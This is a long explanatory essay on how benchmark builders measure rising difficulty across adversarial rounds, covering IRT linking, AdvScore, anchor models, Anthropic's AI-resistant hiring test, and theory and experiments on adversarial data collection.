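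A rise of 1.4 units in difficulty can look large or small in percentage points, because it would lower one model's accuracy from 95% to 82% and another's from 10% to 3%. With 200 items per round, each held-out model's shift has a standard error of about 0.2 units, so a rise of 1.4 units would be clear but one of 0.3 would not.

The other precautions can change this estimate considerably. Suppose an audit finds that a fifth of the answer keys in round 2 are wrong, and none in round 1. If model A was marked wrong on all of those items, it solved 62.5% of the rest, and its shift was only 0.9 units. Or suppose all the keys are correct, but model A's score on the unscreened drafts fell from 88% to 73%, a shift of 1.0 units. Then most of the rise in difficulty came from harder drafts, and only about 0.4 units came from what the builders did with them.

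### When the one-parameter model fits badly

The formula assumes that a very weak solver scores close to 0%, which is wrong for multiple-choice items. A simple correction is to replace a score *s* with (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*), where *g* is the chance level. On four-option questions, a score of 40% then becomes 20%. With this correction, the shifts between successive rounds of the three-round Adversarial NLI are about 0.8 and 0.3 units for OLMo 3 32B, and about 1.1 and 0.2 for XLNet. Most of the rise still came between the first two rounds.

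It also fits badly when a round mixes items of very different difficulty. If half of round 2 were as easy as round 1 and the other half were impossible, model A would fall from 80% to 40% and model B from 60% to 30%. Their shifts would be 1.8 and 1.3 units, so no single number would describe the rise for both models. The same can happen if the new items need another skill, such as calculus in a test of web search, because a model may be good at one skill and bad at the other.

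Unequal shifts are therefore a warning sign, but detecting them reliably takes many models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six models' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, by converting the scores as in the table and fitting a line to them. A slope of 1 would mean that all the models had shifted equally, and the estimate was 0.98. But the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 1.16, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between the shifts of strong and weak models. Costa estimates that detecting a slope that is off by 10% would take about 23 models. The slope also depends on the scale, and for the same six models it was 1.31 in plain percentages.

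Giving each item its own difficulty would handle mixed rounds better, but it requires far more data. Human exams usually have many more test takers than questions, whereas AI benchmarks often have tens of thousands of items and only tens or hundreds of models. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) reports that statistical models based only on right and wrong answers become unstable when items far outnumber the AI models tested. It gets more information from each response by also using which wrong option a model chose. A builder with a handful of held-out models is safer using one difficulty per round, though this is cruder.

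### AdvScore: hard for models, or just badly written?

Held-out models score lower on both difficult and unclear items, so their scores can't distinguish the two. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor et al., 2024) addresses this with AdvScore, a measure derived from fitting people and models on the same scale.

They use a two-parameter model, in which each item has a difficulty and a discrimination *γ*, which measures how strongly the result depends on ability:

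*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*γ*(ability − difficulty))).

From the people who answered, they take those of above-average ability and find their mean ability, and they do the same for the models. The margin *μ* is the difference between the two groups' chances of solving the item. If the skilled people have an ability of 1 and the skilled models 0, an item with difficulty 0.5 and *γ* = 2 gives people a 73% chance and models 27%, so *μ* is 0.46. The full score is

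AdvScore = *μ* × (1 + *κ*) / (1 + *δ*).

Here *κ* is a bonus for items that separate strong solvers from weak ones. Under the paper's definition, it equals 1 − exp(−*γ*), which is 0.86 in this example. The discount *δ* measures how much the chances vary among the most able people. If *δ* were 0.05, the item would score 0.82.

Bad items usually score close to zero. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could mean the country or the US state, so a right answer has little to do with ability. Its *γ* is therefore near zero, which gives both groups about a 50% chance of answering correctly and leaves almost no margin between them. If an item has a wrong answer key that nobody matches, its estimated difficulty is very high, so both groups' chances are near 0% and the margin is again close to zero.

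The discount is supposed to penalize ambiguity, but it does less than its description suggests. Every expert gets the same 50% on the Georgia question, so the formula gives a *δ* of zero, and the score stays low only because the margin is missing. AdvScore also can't detect an item whose answer key most people agree with for a bad reason, such as the one in Adversarial NLI that treats "some" as contradicting "all". Such an item looks good because people match the key and models don't.

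### Datasets that lost their hold

Sung and colleagues also used AdvScore to build AdvQA, a dataset of trivia questions. Writers in a competition produced 399 questions, seeing as they typed how several small models responded. An expert editor filtered these, and then eight teams of trivia experts played against models and flagged bad questions, which left 182. One question asks for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. People answered "Putin", while GPT-4 answered "Russia".

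The team then compared AdvQA with three older datasets, using ten models released between 2020 and 2024:

| Dataset | Task | Margin *μ* | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Trivia | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Trivia | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Judging factual claims | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | Two-step questions | −0.12 | −0.21 |

A negative score means that skilled models did better than skilled people. When Sung and colleagues added the models year by year, TrickMe had the highest score in 2020 but declined sharply over the next four years. FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022. AdvQA declined least. Its 2020 score is based on a single model, one of those the writers were trying to fool, so selection probably inflated the score and made AdvQA's decline look larger than it was.

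The comparison between datasets is less reliable because different people answered them. AdvQA's solvers included teams of three or four trivia experts, while Bamboogle's were online workers, so part of the gap between 0.31 and −0.21 may come from differences between the solvers. The decline within a dataset isn't affected, since its human answers stayed the same as the researchers added models. But the newest models tested were Llama 3 and Command R+, so AdvQA may well be less difficult for models released since then.

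AdvScore measures the gap between how well people and models do, rather than difficulty itself. If a new round is equally harder for both, that gap may not change. AdvScore is also of little use for questions like those in FrontierMath, which almost nobody can answer outside their own specialty. For a series of rounds, it works best alongside the held-out scores, to show whether later rounds are harder only for models.

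### Correcting for a harder mix of items

Screening changes a test's mix of easy and hard items. If a model solves 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, it scores 80% on a test with four easy items for every hard one. On a screened test with only 30% easy items, it scores 55%. Its ability hasn't changed, and anyone who knows the two mixes can convert one score into the other.

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo tested this correction on three sets of images in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (ECAI 2023). They defined an image's difficulty as the average error of many earlier classifiers on it, and sorted the images into five difficulty levels. A model's overall score is the sum of *p*(*h*) × *R*(*h*) over all levels, where *p*(*h*) is the share of images at level *h* and *R*(*h*) is the model's accuracy at that level. To recover the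 score on the original test, they combined the accuracies measured on the harder test with the original test's shares.

A harder version of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, combined ordinary images with an equal number of the hardest ones available. A neural network trained on this version scored 69.1% on its test images. The correction predicted a score of 76.4% on the original mix of images, and the measured score was 76.7%.

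The correction works only if the items at each difficulty level are of the same kind in both tests. When Mehrbakhsh and colleagues also changed how many hard images of each type of object the test contained, the predictions got worse. For one network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the correction predicted 78.8%, but the true score was 75.0%. They also warn that the correction fails when people construct hard items specially instead of drawing them from the original source.

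The correction therefore can't be used for most refinement and model-in-the-loop writing, but it suits screening. For example, it can recover a held-out model's score on the full pool if enough easy items survive to measure the model's accuracy on them. It doesn't work for the reference model, which failed the surviving items at every level.

### Anchors, and a system that relied on one

Putting scores from different rounds on one scale requires something that stays the same between rounds, which researchers call an anchor. It can be a set of items that appears in every round, or a model that takes every round, like the held-out models above. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models as anchors to link separately analyzed parts of a benchmark, since every model has answered every item.

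*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relies on a single anchor. An AI agent writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and rewrites its own code to improve. If the best agent in a generation solves more than 30% of the benchmark's 76 problems, the system replaces up to six problems that every agent in that generation solved. The new problems come from the same level, or from the next level once the best agent has mastered the current one.

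The system then runs the best agent again on the updated benchmark. If that agent scored *r*₁ before the update and *r*₂ after it, the difficulty coefficient *c* becomes *c* × *r*₁ / *r*₂. For example, a fall from 40% to 32% multiplies *c* by 1.25. Multiplying any agent's score by the current coefficient gives a normalized score, which should be comparable across generations. Over 15 generations, the coefficient rose from 1.00 to 3.17.

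The ratio depends on which agent serves as the anchor, so it doesn't mean that the benchmark became about three times as hard. In the worked example, the same rise gives a coefficient of 1.6 with model A as the anchor (80/50) and 2.2 with model B (60/27).

Luck may also push the coefficient up. The anchor is chosen for having the top score, which may be partly luck, so it would tend to score lower on a second run even if the benchmark stayed the same (the winner's curse). The coefficient rose at 11 updates. If luck had added 3% each time, it would have reached 1.38 without any change in difficulty. The language model behind the agents always picks its most likely next word, which limits this effect, but the team reports that its output still varied on borderline problems.

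A separate test of 244 problems, which the system never used for selection, provides a check on the normalized scores. An agent from generation 2 solved 61.8% of the benchmark when the coefficient was 1.11, and an agent from generation 9 solved 32.9% when it was 2.07. Their normalized scores are almost identical, at 0.69 and 0.68. But on the separate test, the generation 2 agent solved 38.9% of the problems and the generation 9 agent solved 11.9%, slightly less than the agent the process started from.

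The coefficient has some value, since an agent from generation 15 had both a high normalized score (0.96) and the best result on the separate test (45.1%). The separate test contains a narrower range of problems than the benchmark, which may explain part of the mismatch. Li and colleagues ran the experiment only once and used the separate test, not the coefficient, for their main comparison. Running the starting agent and several later ones on every version of the benchmark would have been a better way to measure difficulty.

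### How errors build up along a chain

When each round is linked only to the one before it, errors accumulate. Suppose each link has a standard error of 0.2 units. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error after nine links is 0.2 × √9 = 0.6 units. A consistent bias doesn't cancel, so if every link overstates the rise by 0.1 units, the total after nine links is 0.9 units too high.

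A builder can avoid the chain by linking each round directly to one fixed round. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) do this for Duolingo's English test in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*. They analyze four quarters of test results separately, then use shared items to link the first, second and fourth quarters to the third. They calculate each link 200 times with slightly different plausible item difficulties, so that the final results reflect the link's uncertainty. The resulting difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of the whole year's data.

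After a first estimate of the link, they also drop the 10% of anchor items that fit it worst and estimate again, up to five times. AI benchmarks need this step because old items are often public and can end up in a new model's training data. The model then does too well on the anchors, which makes the new round look harder than it is. Dropping the worst-fitting items helps if only a few anchors have leaked, but not if most have.

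*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) checks for a related problem called differential item functioning, in which an item is unusually hard or easy for one group even after allowing for the overall difference between groups. The paper compares versions of a benchmark in different languages. Its anchors are the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages. A builder could similarly look for anchors that are stable across model families.

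Direct links work poorly between rounds that differ greatly in difficulty, though. If every round were 1.4 units harder than the last, a model that scored 95% on round 1 would score under 2% on round 6. Neither score would help much in measuring difficulty, because an anchor is most informative when it scores near 50%. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) therefore builds its anchor set only from items that at least one model on a panel solves between 20% and 80% of the time. If a new model is too strong or too weak for these items, the system generates items near its level and adds them to the scale. A long series of rounds needs something similar, with stronger anchor models added before the old ones' scores drop close to zero.

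### Epoch AI's common scale

Epoch AI has built a scale of this kind from benchmarks that nobody designed to fit together. It used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including WinoGrande, HellaSwag and Adversarial NLI. Each model *m* gets a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

This is the same two-parameter formula, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Such a scale needs a fixed zero and a fixed unit, so Epoch AI set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect their benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

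Some outside evidence supports the scale. A model's capability correlates well with the logarithm of how long people need for the tasks it can complete (*R*² = 0.85), and these times were not used in the fit. But Epoch AI thinks the scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on those, and such scores provide little information about how hard a test is. Overestimation is a particular risk when benchmarks are built in rounds, because the latest round always has the fewest good scores.

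A builder could add each round to this scale as a separate benchmark, leaving out the reference model's scores. But a benchmark with five rounds would then count five times in the fit that estimates each model's capability. It would be safer to estimate capabilities from other benchmarks first, then use those estimates to find the difficulty of each round.

### Weaker signs of difficulty

Builders sometimes cite indirect signs of rising difficulty instead, such as the number of tries writers need to fool the reference model. A writer needs five tries on average if the model solves 80% of drafts, and ten if it solves 90%. The number can double even if the items that finally fool the model are no harder to answer. The time writers spend per item has the same weakness, and also depends on the length of the texts and how practiced the writers are.

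Harder problems often need more steps, so answer length can indicate difficulty, and it is more useful if the same held-out model answers every round. It is misleading when problems are tedious rather than hard. For example, adding 500 numbers by hand takes many steps, but a model that can run Python can do it in one line.

A language model's rating of how hard an item looks is probably the least reliable sign of difficulty, since models solved most of ATAD's "Impossible" items. Predictions from an item's text can still be a good starting point. Jewsbury and colleagues use them for new questions that few people have answered, then gradually give more weight to real answers as they come in.

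### What a benchmark release should report

- The items and keys of every round, with the rule for keeping, dropping or rewriting an item
- The exact versions of the reference models, with their scores listed separately
- The held-out models' scores on every round and on a sample of unscreened drafts, with several fresh answers per item
- The shift between rounds for each held-out model, with its standard error
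- Who the human solvers were, and how they scored on each round
- The share of wrong keys that an audit found in each round
- The anchors, and the number of links between the newest round and the first

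## What happens after many rounds?

Testing on held-out models can show that each round is harder than the last, but not that the rounds still test the same skill. Builders who keep removing problems the latest model can solve may end up with problems very different from the ones they set out to write. The fullest public account of this drift concerns a hiring test at Anthropic.

### A hiring test that Claude kept passing

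Performance engineers at Anthropic make programs run faster on AI chips. In late 2023 the company had too many promising applicants to interview them all, so Tristan Hume, now a lead on the performance team, spent two weeks designing a take-home test (Hume, *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, 2026).

Applicants get a slow program for a simulated chip and rewrite it to finish in fewer clock cycles, the chip's basic time steps. They originally had four hours and could use AI tools, as they would at work. Hume wanted a task that resembled the job and offered many ways to improve the program, so that no score would depend on one insight. More than 1,000 people have taken the test. His evidence that the test worked is mostly anecdotal. For example, the top scorer among the early applicants soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch.

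Claude is in effect the reference model here, because the test is useful only while good applicants can beat what Claude produces alone. Otherwise, applicants do best by letting Claude do the whole task, and the scores can't be used to judge them.

By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better to give the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all the human solutions. Hume looked for the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started version 2 of the test from there. According to documentation hosted on Mintlify, the new starting program took 18,532 cycles, compared with 147,734 for the original, making it about eight times as fast. Hume also gave the chip new features, dropped a part of the task that Claude had solved, and cut the time limit from four hours to two because scheduling the longer test had delayed hiring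 by weeks.

Version 2 lasted several months. A pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory prevented any further speedup. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a trick it had missed. After two hours it had matched the best human score for that time limit, set by someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

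Hume's published cycle counts show how much a model's result depends on how long it runs and on the software around it (fewer cycles are better):

| Solver | Time | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, in Anthropic's test software | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Best person, approximately | 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in Anthropic's test software | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in Anthropic's test software | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
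| Claude Opus 4.5, in an improved version of that software | Many hours | 1,363 |

When Hume wrote, the best person with unlimited time was still well ahead of all these results, but few applicants can spend unlimited time on a test.

### Harder for Claude, but possible in two hours

Some colleagues suggested banning AI tools. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and he wanted applicants to work as they would on the job. Others suggested requiring applicants to beat Claude's result by a wide margin. But people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and Hume expected them to trail behind Claude for the rest.

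Hume therefore drafted a new task from one of the trickiest problems he had solved at work: rearranging data on a chip without causing memory accesses to collide. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole computation instead. Hume changed the task to rule out that approach, and the model no longer found the best solution. The draft seemed ready, but the model solved the problem when he gave it more time to think.

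Whether a reference model fails an item can depend on its thinking budget, so a builder who screens at a low budget will keep items that the same model can solve at a higher one. Hume attributes this failure to Claude having plenty of examples to learn from, since engineers on many platforms have struggled with this kind of problem.

For the next draft, Hume looked for something much less familiar and took the idea from Zachtronics games, in which players write programs under odd restrictions. In the new test, applicants solve puzzles with a tiny instruction set, using as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle. Hume wrote more, and had colleagues confirm that people less familiar with the puzzles could still beat Claude. He writes that early scores fit the quality of applicants' past work, but he gives no figures.

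The two-hour limit restricted the task's designer more than anything else. If the only requirement had been that Claude fail, he could have made the task longer or more obscure. But an engineer also had to understand the problem and make good progress in two hours. Benchmark builders who want a human baseline face a similar limit, since someone has to solve the items. As models improve, fewer problems are too hard for the model but still manageable for a person in the time allowed, and those that remain may not resemble the work the test is meant to measure.

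Performance engineers at Anthropic now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, system design, checking that systems work correctly and simplifying Claude's code. Hume says these skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time. He regrets losing the realism of the original test and writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have." He defends the puzzles by saying that they simulate *novel* work. That is plausible if engineers are most useful where Claude has little to draw on, but only how they later perform on the job can confirm it.

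Hume's account ends in January 2026. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 in July, which may be able to solve these puzzles too.

Another Anthropic manager, Felix Rieseberg, retired a test instead of making it harder when he stopped giving applicants coding interviews in October 2026. Rieseberg has led engineering on Claude.ai, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). He writes in *Hunger beats tenure* (2026) that his team's most effective people succeed regardless of how well they do on such tests. If he is right, a harder coding problem would not have helped, because the skill itself matters less than it used to. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues likewise report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that hiring managers there increasingly stress autonomy and judgment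 over technical expertise.

### The skills that drop out

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) had worried about the same kind of drift in AI benchmarks. They argue that a good benchmark covers the full range of skills that a task requires. Choosing items because a model fails them can remove tests of skills that the model has mastered but the task still requires.

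In an invented example, a pool of reading questions has three types, and the builders keep the questions that a reference model fails. Model M has the same success rates as the reference model, while model N is good at date arithmetic but bad at simple facts.

| Question type | Share of pool | Share after screening | M's accuracy | N's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 60% | 20% | 95% | 60% |
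| Combining facts | 30% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Date arithmetic | 10% | 40% | 40% | 90% |

On the full pool, M scores 85% and N scores 69%. If the models' accuracy on each type stays the same after screening, M scores 67% on the new test and N scores 80%. The screened test is harder for M, but it hides N's weakness on simple facts. Separate scores for each type would show that weakness, but a second screen would reduce simple facts to about 3% of the test, too few to measure accuracy on them well.

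Bowman and Dahl also object that such tests reward models for being different from the reference model rather than better. A new model can do well by making fewer mistakes than the reference model or just by making different ones, since the builders have removed most of the items that would expose mistakes the reference model doesn't make. A developer could even avoid the reference model's training data so that a new model makes different mistakes. Phang and colleagues' results support part of this objection, since models usually fell in the ranking when their own base model had filtered the test. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that many adversarial items may give too much weight to rare events.

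Bowman and Dahl would prefer fixed benchmarks with broad coverage, careful labels and many more items. They estimate that 500,000 simple inference items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. They want large benchmarks because small gains are hard to detect when scores are near 100%. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of a model's errors as going from 80% to 81%, but they say the smaller gain takes about a hundred times as many items to detect. The usual formula for a score's standard error gives a factor of about 12, which is still a large increase when only experts can write the questions.

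### A randomized test of adversarial writing

Two experiments in 2021 tested whether items written to fool a model are good *training* data. At the time, developers usually trained a model on each benchmark's own training set, which is much less common now. But the experiments also show how people's questions change when they try to fool a model.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned online workers to three groups. The first wrote reading-comprehension questions to fool the language model BERT, the second wrote questions to fool another model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups used the same pool of Wikipedia passages. The team then trained models on equal-sized sets of ordinary and adversarial questions.

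Training on adversarial questions helped models on other adversarial tests. After training on questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 21.9% of the AdversarialQA questions written against RoBERTa, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. But on 9 of 12 other datasets, most of them not adversarial, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones, and by more than 10 points on six.

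Some of the damage came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on a random sample of the same writers' questions, whether or not they had fooled BERT. On SQuAD, RoBERTa scored 60.0% after training on the questions that fooled BERT, 65.4% after training on the random sample and 66.4% after training on ordinary questions. The questions that fooled BERT may also have had more wrong answer keys, because other workers checked only about 20% of the questions collected.

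The questions changed in the way Bowman and Dahl feared. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 asked "when", compared with 103 of 1,130 chosen at random from those written to fool BERT and 50 of 1,130 that did fool it. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was already good at such questions, so writers had less reason to ask them. A test made only of questions that fooled BERT would reveal little about how well a model handles dates.

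### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) to see whether the benefits take longer to appear. To make this affordable, they used only ten paragraphs. For each paragraph, workers wrote statements that it entailed and statements that it didn't.

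The team compared data from workers who wrote statements with no model, against a model that never changed, or against a model retrained after every round. Each method produced 550 statements per round, and other workers checked every label. The team then trained RoBERTa on the data from each method and tested it on nearly 1,000 items that experts had written about the same paragraphs without a model.

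Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By round 20, data written against the retrained model gave the best accuracy, 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than ordinary data. This implies that ordinary data gave an accuracy of about 79%. Data written against the fixed model gave results in between. People scored 93.2%.

A different model, ALBERT, also did better with the data written against the retrained RoBERTa. It reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% with the ordinary data, which is about 16% fewer errors. Each adversarial item cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues judged a smaller adversarial set to be better value.

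However, the benefit was limited to the ten paragraphs. On HANS and part of MultiNLI, all three methods left the model's accuracy about the same as it was before any of this training.

### Why one experiment found harm and the other found gains

The two results are compatible. Wallace and colleagues also found ordinary data better at first, and one round may be too early to see a gain. By the end, Wallace's group had nearly 700 verified statements per paragraph, while Kaushik and colleagues' set for BERT had about three training questions per passage. A few unusual examples can mislead a model about a text, but several hundred may cover most of what someone could ask about it.

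The two experiments' results also come mostly from different kinds of test data. Wallace and colleagues found gains on new statements about familiar paragraphs. Kaushik and colleagues found harm mostly on unfamiliar datasets, where Wallace and colleagues found no gain either. The more thorough label checking may also have helped, though neither experiment isolated its effect.

Retraining the reference model seems to have made the statements more varied. Wallace and colleagues measured how closely each statement resembled its nearest neighbor in the same set, with lower scores meaning more variety. The average was 41.2 for ordinary data, 41.9 with the fixed model and 39.5 with the retrained one. The differences are small, but they suggest that writers repeat themselves less and look for new ideas once retraining fixes a weakness they had been exploiting. Bowman and Dahl had expected adversarial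 selection to reduce variety, but in this experiment retraining the reference model prevented that.

### How the builders of Dynabench respond

Kiela, who took part in both experiments, also led the paper on Dynabench, the platform for collecting adversarial items in rounds. In it, Kiela and colleagues concede that adversarial collection may produce unnatural data. Besides keeping the old rounds in use, they recommend adding ordinary data, preferably from natural sources, so that a test measures both average and worst-case performance.

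This advice answers much of the objection about coverage. In the invented example above, a random sample of the original pool would show that N had lost the simple facts. But the advice works only if people report results on the ordinary items and old rounds alongside the newest, hardest ones. It also would not have helped Hume, because he can't fill a two-hour test with tasks that Claude does for the applicant.

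*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* limited the loss by replacing every old task with a harder one, so no skill could disappear just because a model had mastered it. The mix of problems within a task could still change.

Kiela and colleagues also make the more ambitious claim that if old rounds stay in use, any bias in the models will be "fixed in the limit" as people keep finding weaknesses. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt's *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) shows mathematically that this need not happen.

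### What three rounds can guarantee

Their theory describes a process that alternates between training and collecting errors. Let *D* be the full range of cases that a model should handle, and *D*₀ the original data. Round *t* runs as follows:

1. Train a model *hₜ* on the current data *Dₜ*. It gets at most a share *ε* of these data wrong.
2. People find the cases in *D* that *hₜ* gets wrong. Call this batch *Eₜ*.
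3. Mix *D*₀ and all the batches *E*₀ to *Eₜ* in equal parts to form the data for the next round.

At the end, all the trained models vote on each case. For simplicity, suppose that *D*₀ represents *D* perfectly. The first model then gets at most a fraction *ε* of all cases wrong. The second trains on a mix that is half the first model's errors. It gets at most *ε* of this mix wrong, so it fails on at most a fraction 2*ε* of the first model's errors. Both models therefore fail together on at most *ε* × 2*ε* = 2*ε*² of all cases.

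By the same reasoning, the third model shares at most 3*ε*² of error with the first and 6*ε*² with the second. A majority vote of the three models is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, so its error is at most 2*ε*² + 3*ε*² + 6*ε*² = 11*ε*². Three rounds therefore reduce the error from order *ε* to order *ε*².

Shirali and colleagues also studied a two-level design. It runs the three-round process three times, and between runs it treats the vote as a single model and collects that model's errors. The final answer is a vote among the three resulting models, and its error is at most 543*ε*³. They prove that order *ε*³ is the best this design can guarantee, although they had hoped that a second level would square the error again, giving order *ε*⁴.

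| Design | Order of error | *ε* = 0.1, ignoring constants | *ε* = 0.01, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | *ε* | 10% | 1% |
| Three rounds | *ε*² | 1% | 0.11% |
| Two levels, nine rounds in all | *ε*³ | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Because of the constants in the bounds, the guarantee for three rounds improves on that for a single model only when *ε* is below about 9%. At *ε* = 0.1, the bound for three rounds is 11%, worse than the 10% for one model, and the bound for two levels is useless.

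### Why more rounds may not help

Without the second level, the error can stay at order *ε*² no matter how many rounds follow. Suppose *ε* = 0.1 and each model fails on 2.5% of all cases. One twentieth of these failures, or 0.125% of all cases, are the same for every model, and the rest differ from model to model.

The shared cases then make up only 5% of each batch of errors. Because a model is allowed to get 10% of its training mix wrong, it can keep failing the shared cases and still meet its target. The next batch has the same composition, so the next model can fail them too. After 20 rounds, a model can repeat all the errors of an earlier model, because those errors are now such a small part of the mix. Voting can't correct the shared cases, since every model gets them wrong.

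This proves only that progress can stop. To see how often it does, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process many times on CIFAR-10 and SNLI, using small models. They included only items that one such model had already classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible, but the error of the vote leveled off above zero on both datasets. Runs whose early models shared errors in the way the proof describes tended to end with a higher error (correlations of 0.46 and 0.68). Large modern models may behave differently.

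Wallace and colleagues' gains after round four don't contradict the theory, which assumes unlimited data and a vote among models. They collected only 550 statements per round and measured a single model trained on all of them.

The theory also assumes that people can find all of a model's errors and that some model could get every case right. Real projects will fall short of this, so the theory's limits on progress are more convincing than its guarantees.

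The theory also describes models *trained* on the data, not the difficulty of a fixed test. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* could add another round that is much harder for today's models, which score far higher than those of early 2025, and these proofs don't rule that out.

The result on label noise is more relevant to test builders because it describes the data themselves. Suppose that 10% of cases have labels no better than coin tosses, and that a model's own mistakes affect at most another 1% of all cases. The model will disagree with half of the random labels, which is 5% of all cases, so at least five sixths of its apparent errors come from the randomly labeled cases. If these errors are mixed equally with the original data, at least about 47% of the next round's data have random labels, up from 10%. Shirali and colleagues prove that noisy cases can remain a large share of the data for a number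 of rounds proportional to the noise rate divided by *ε*.
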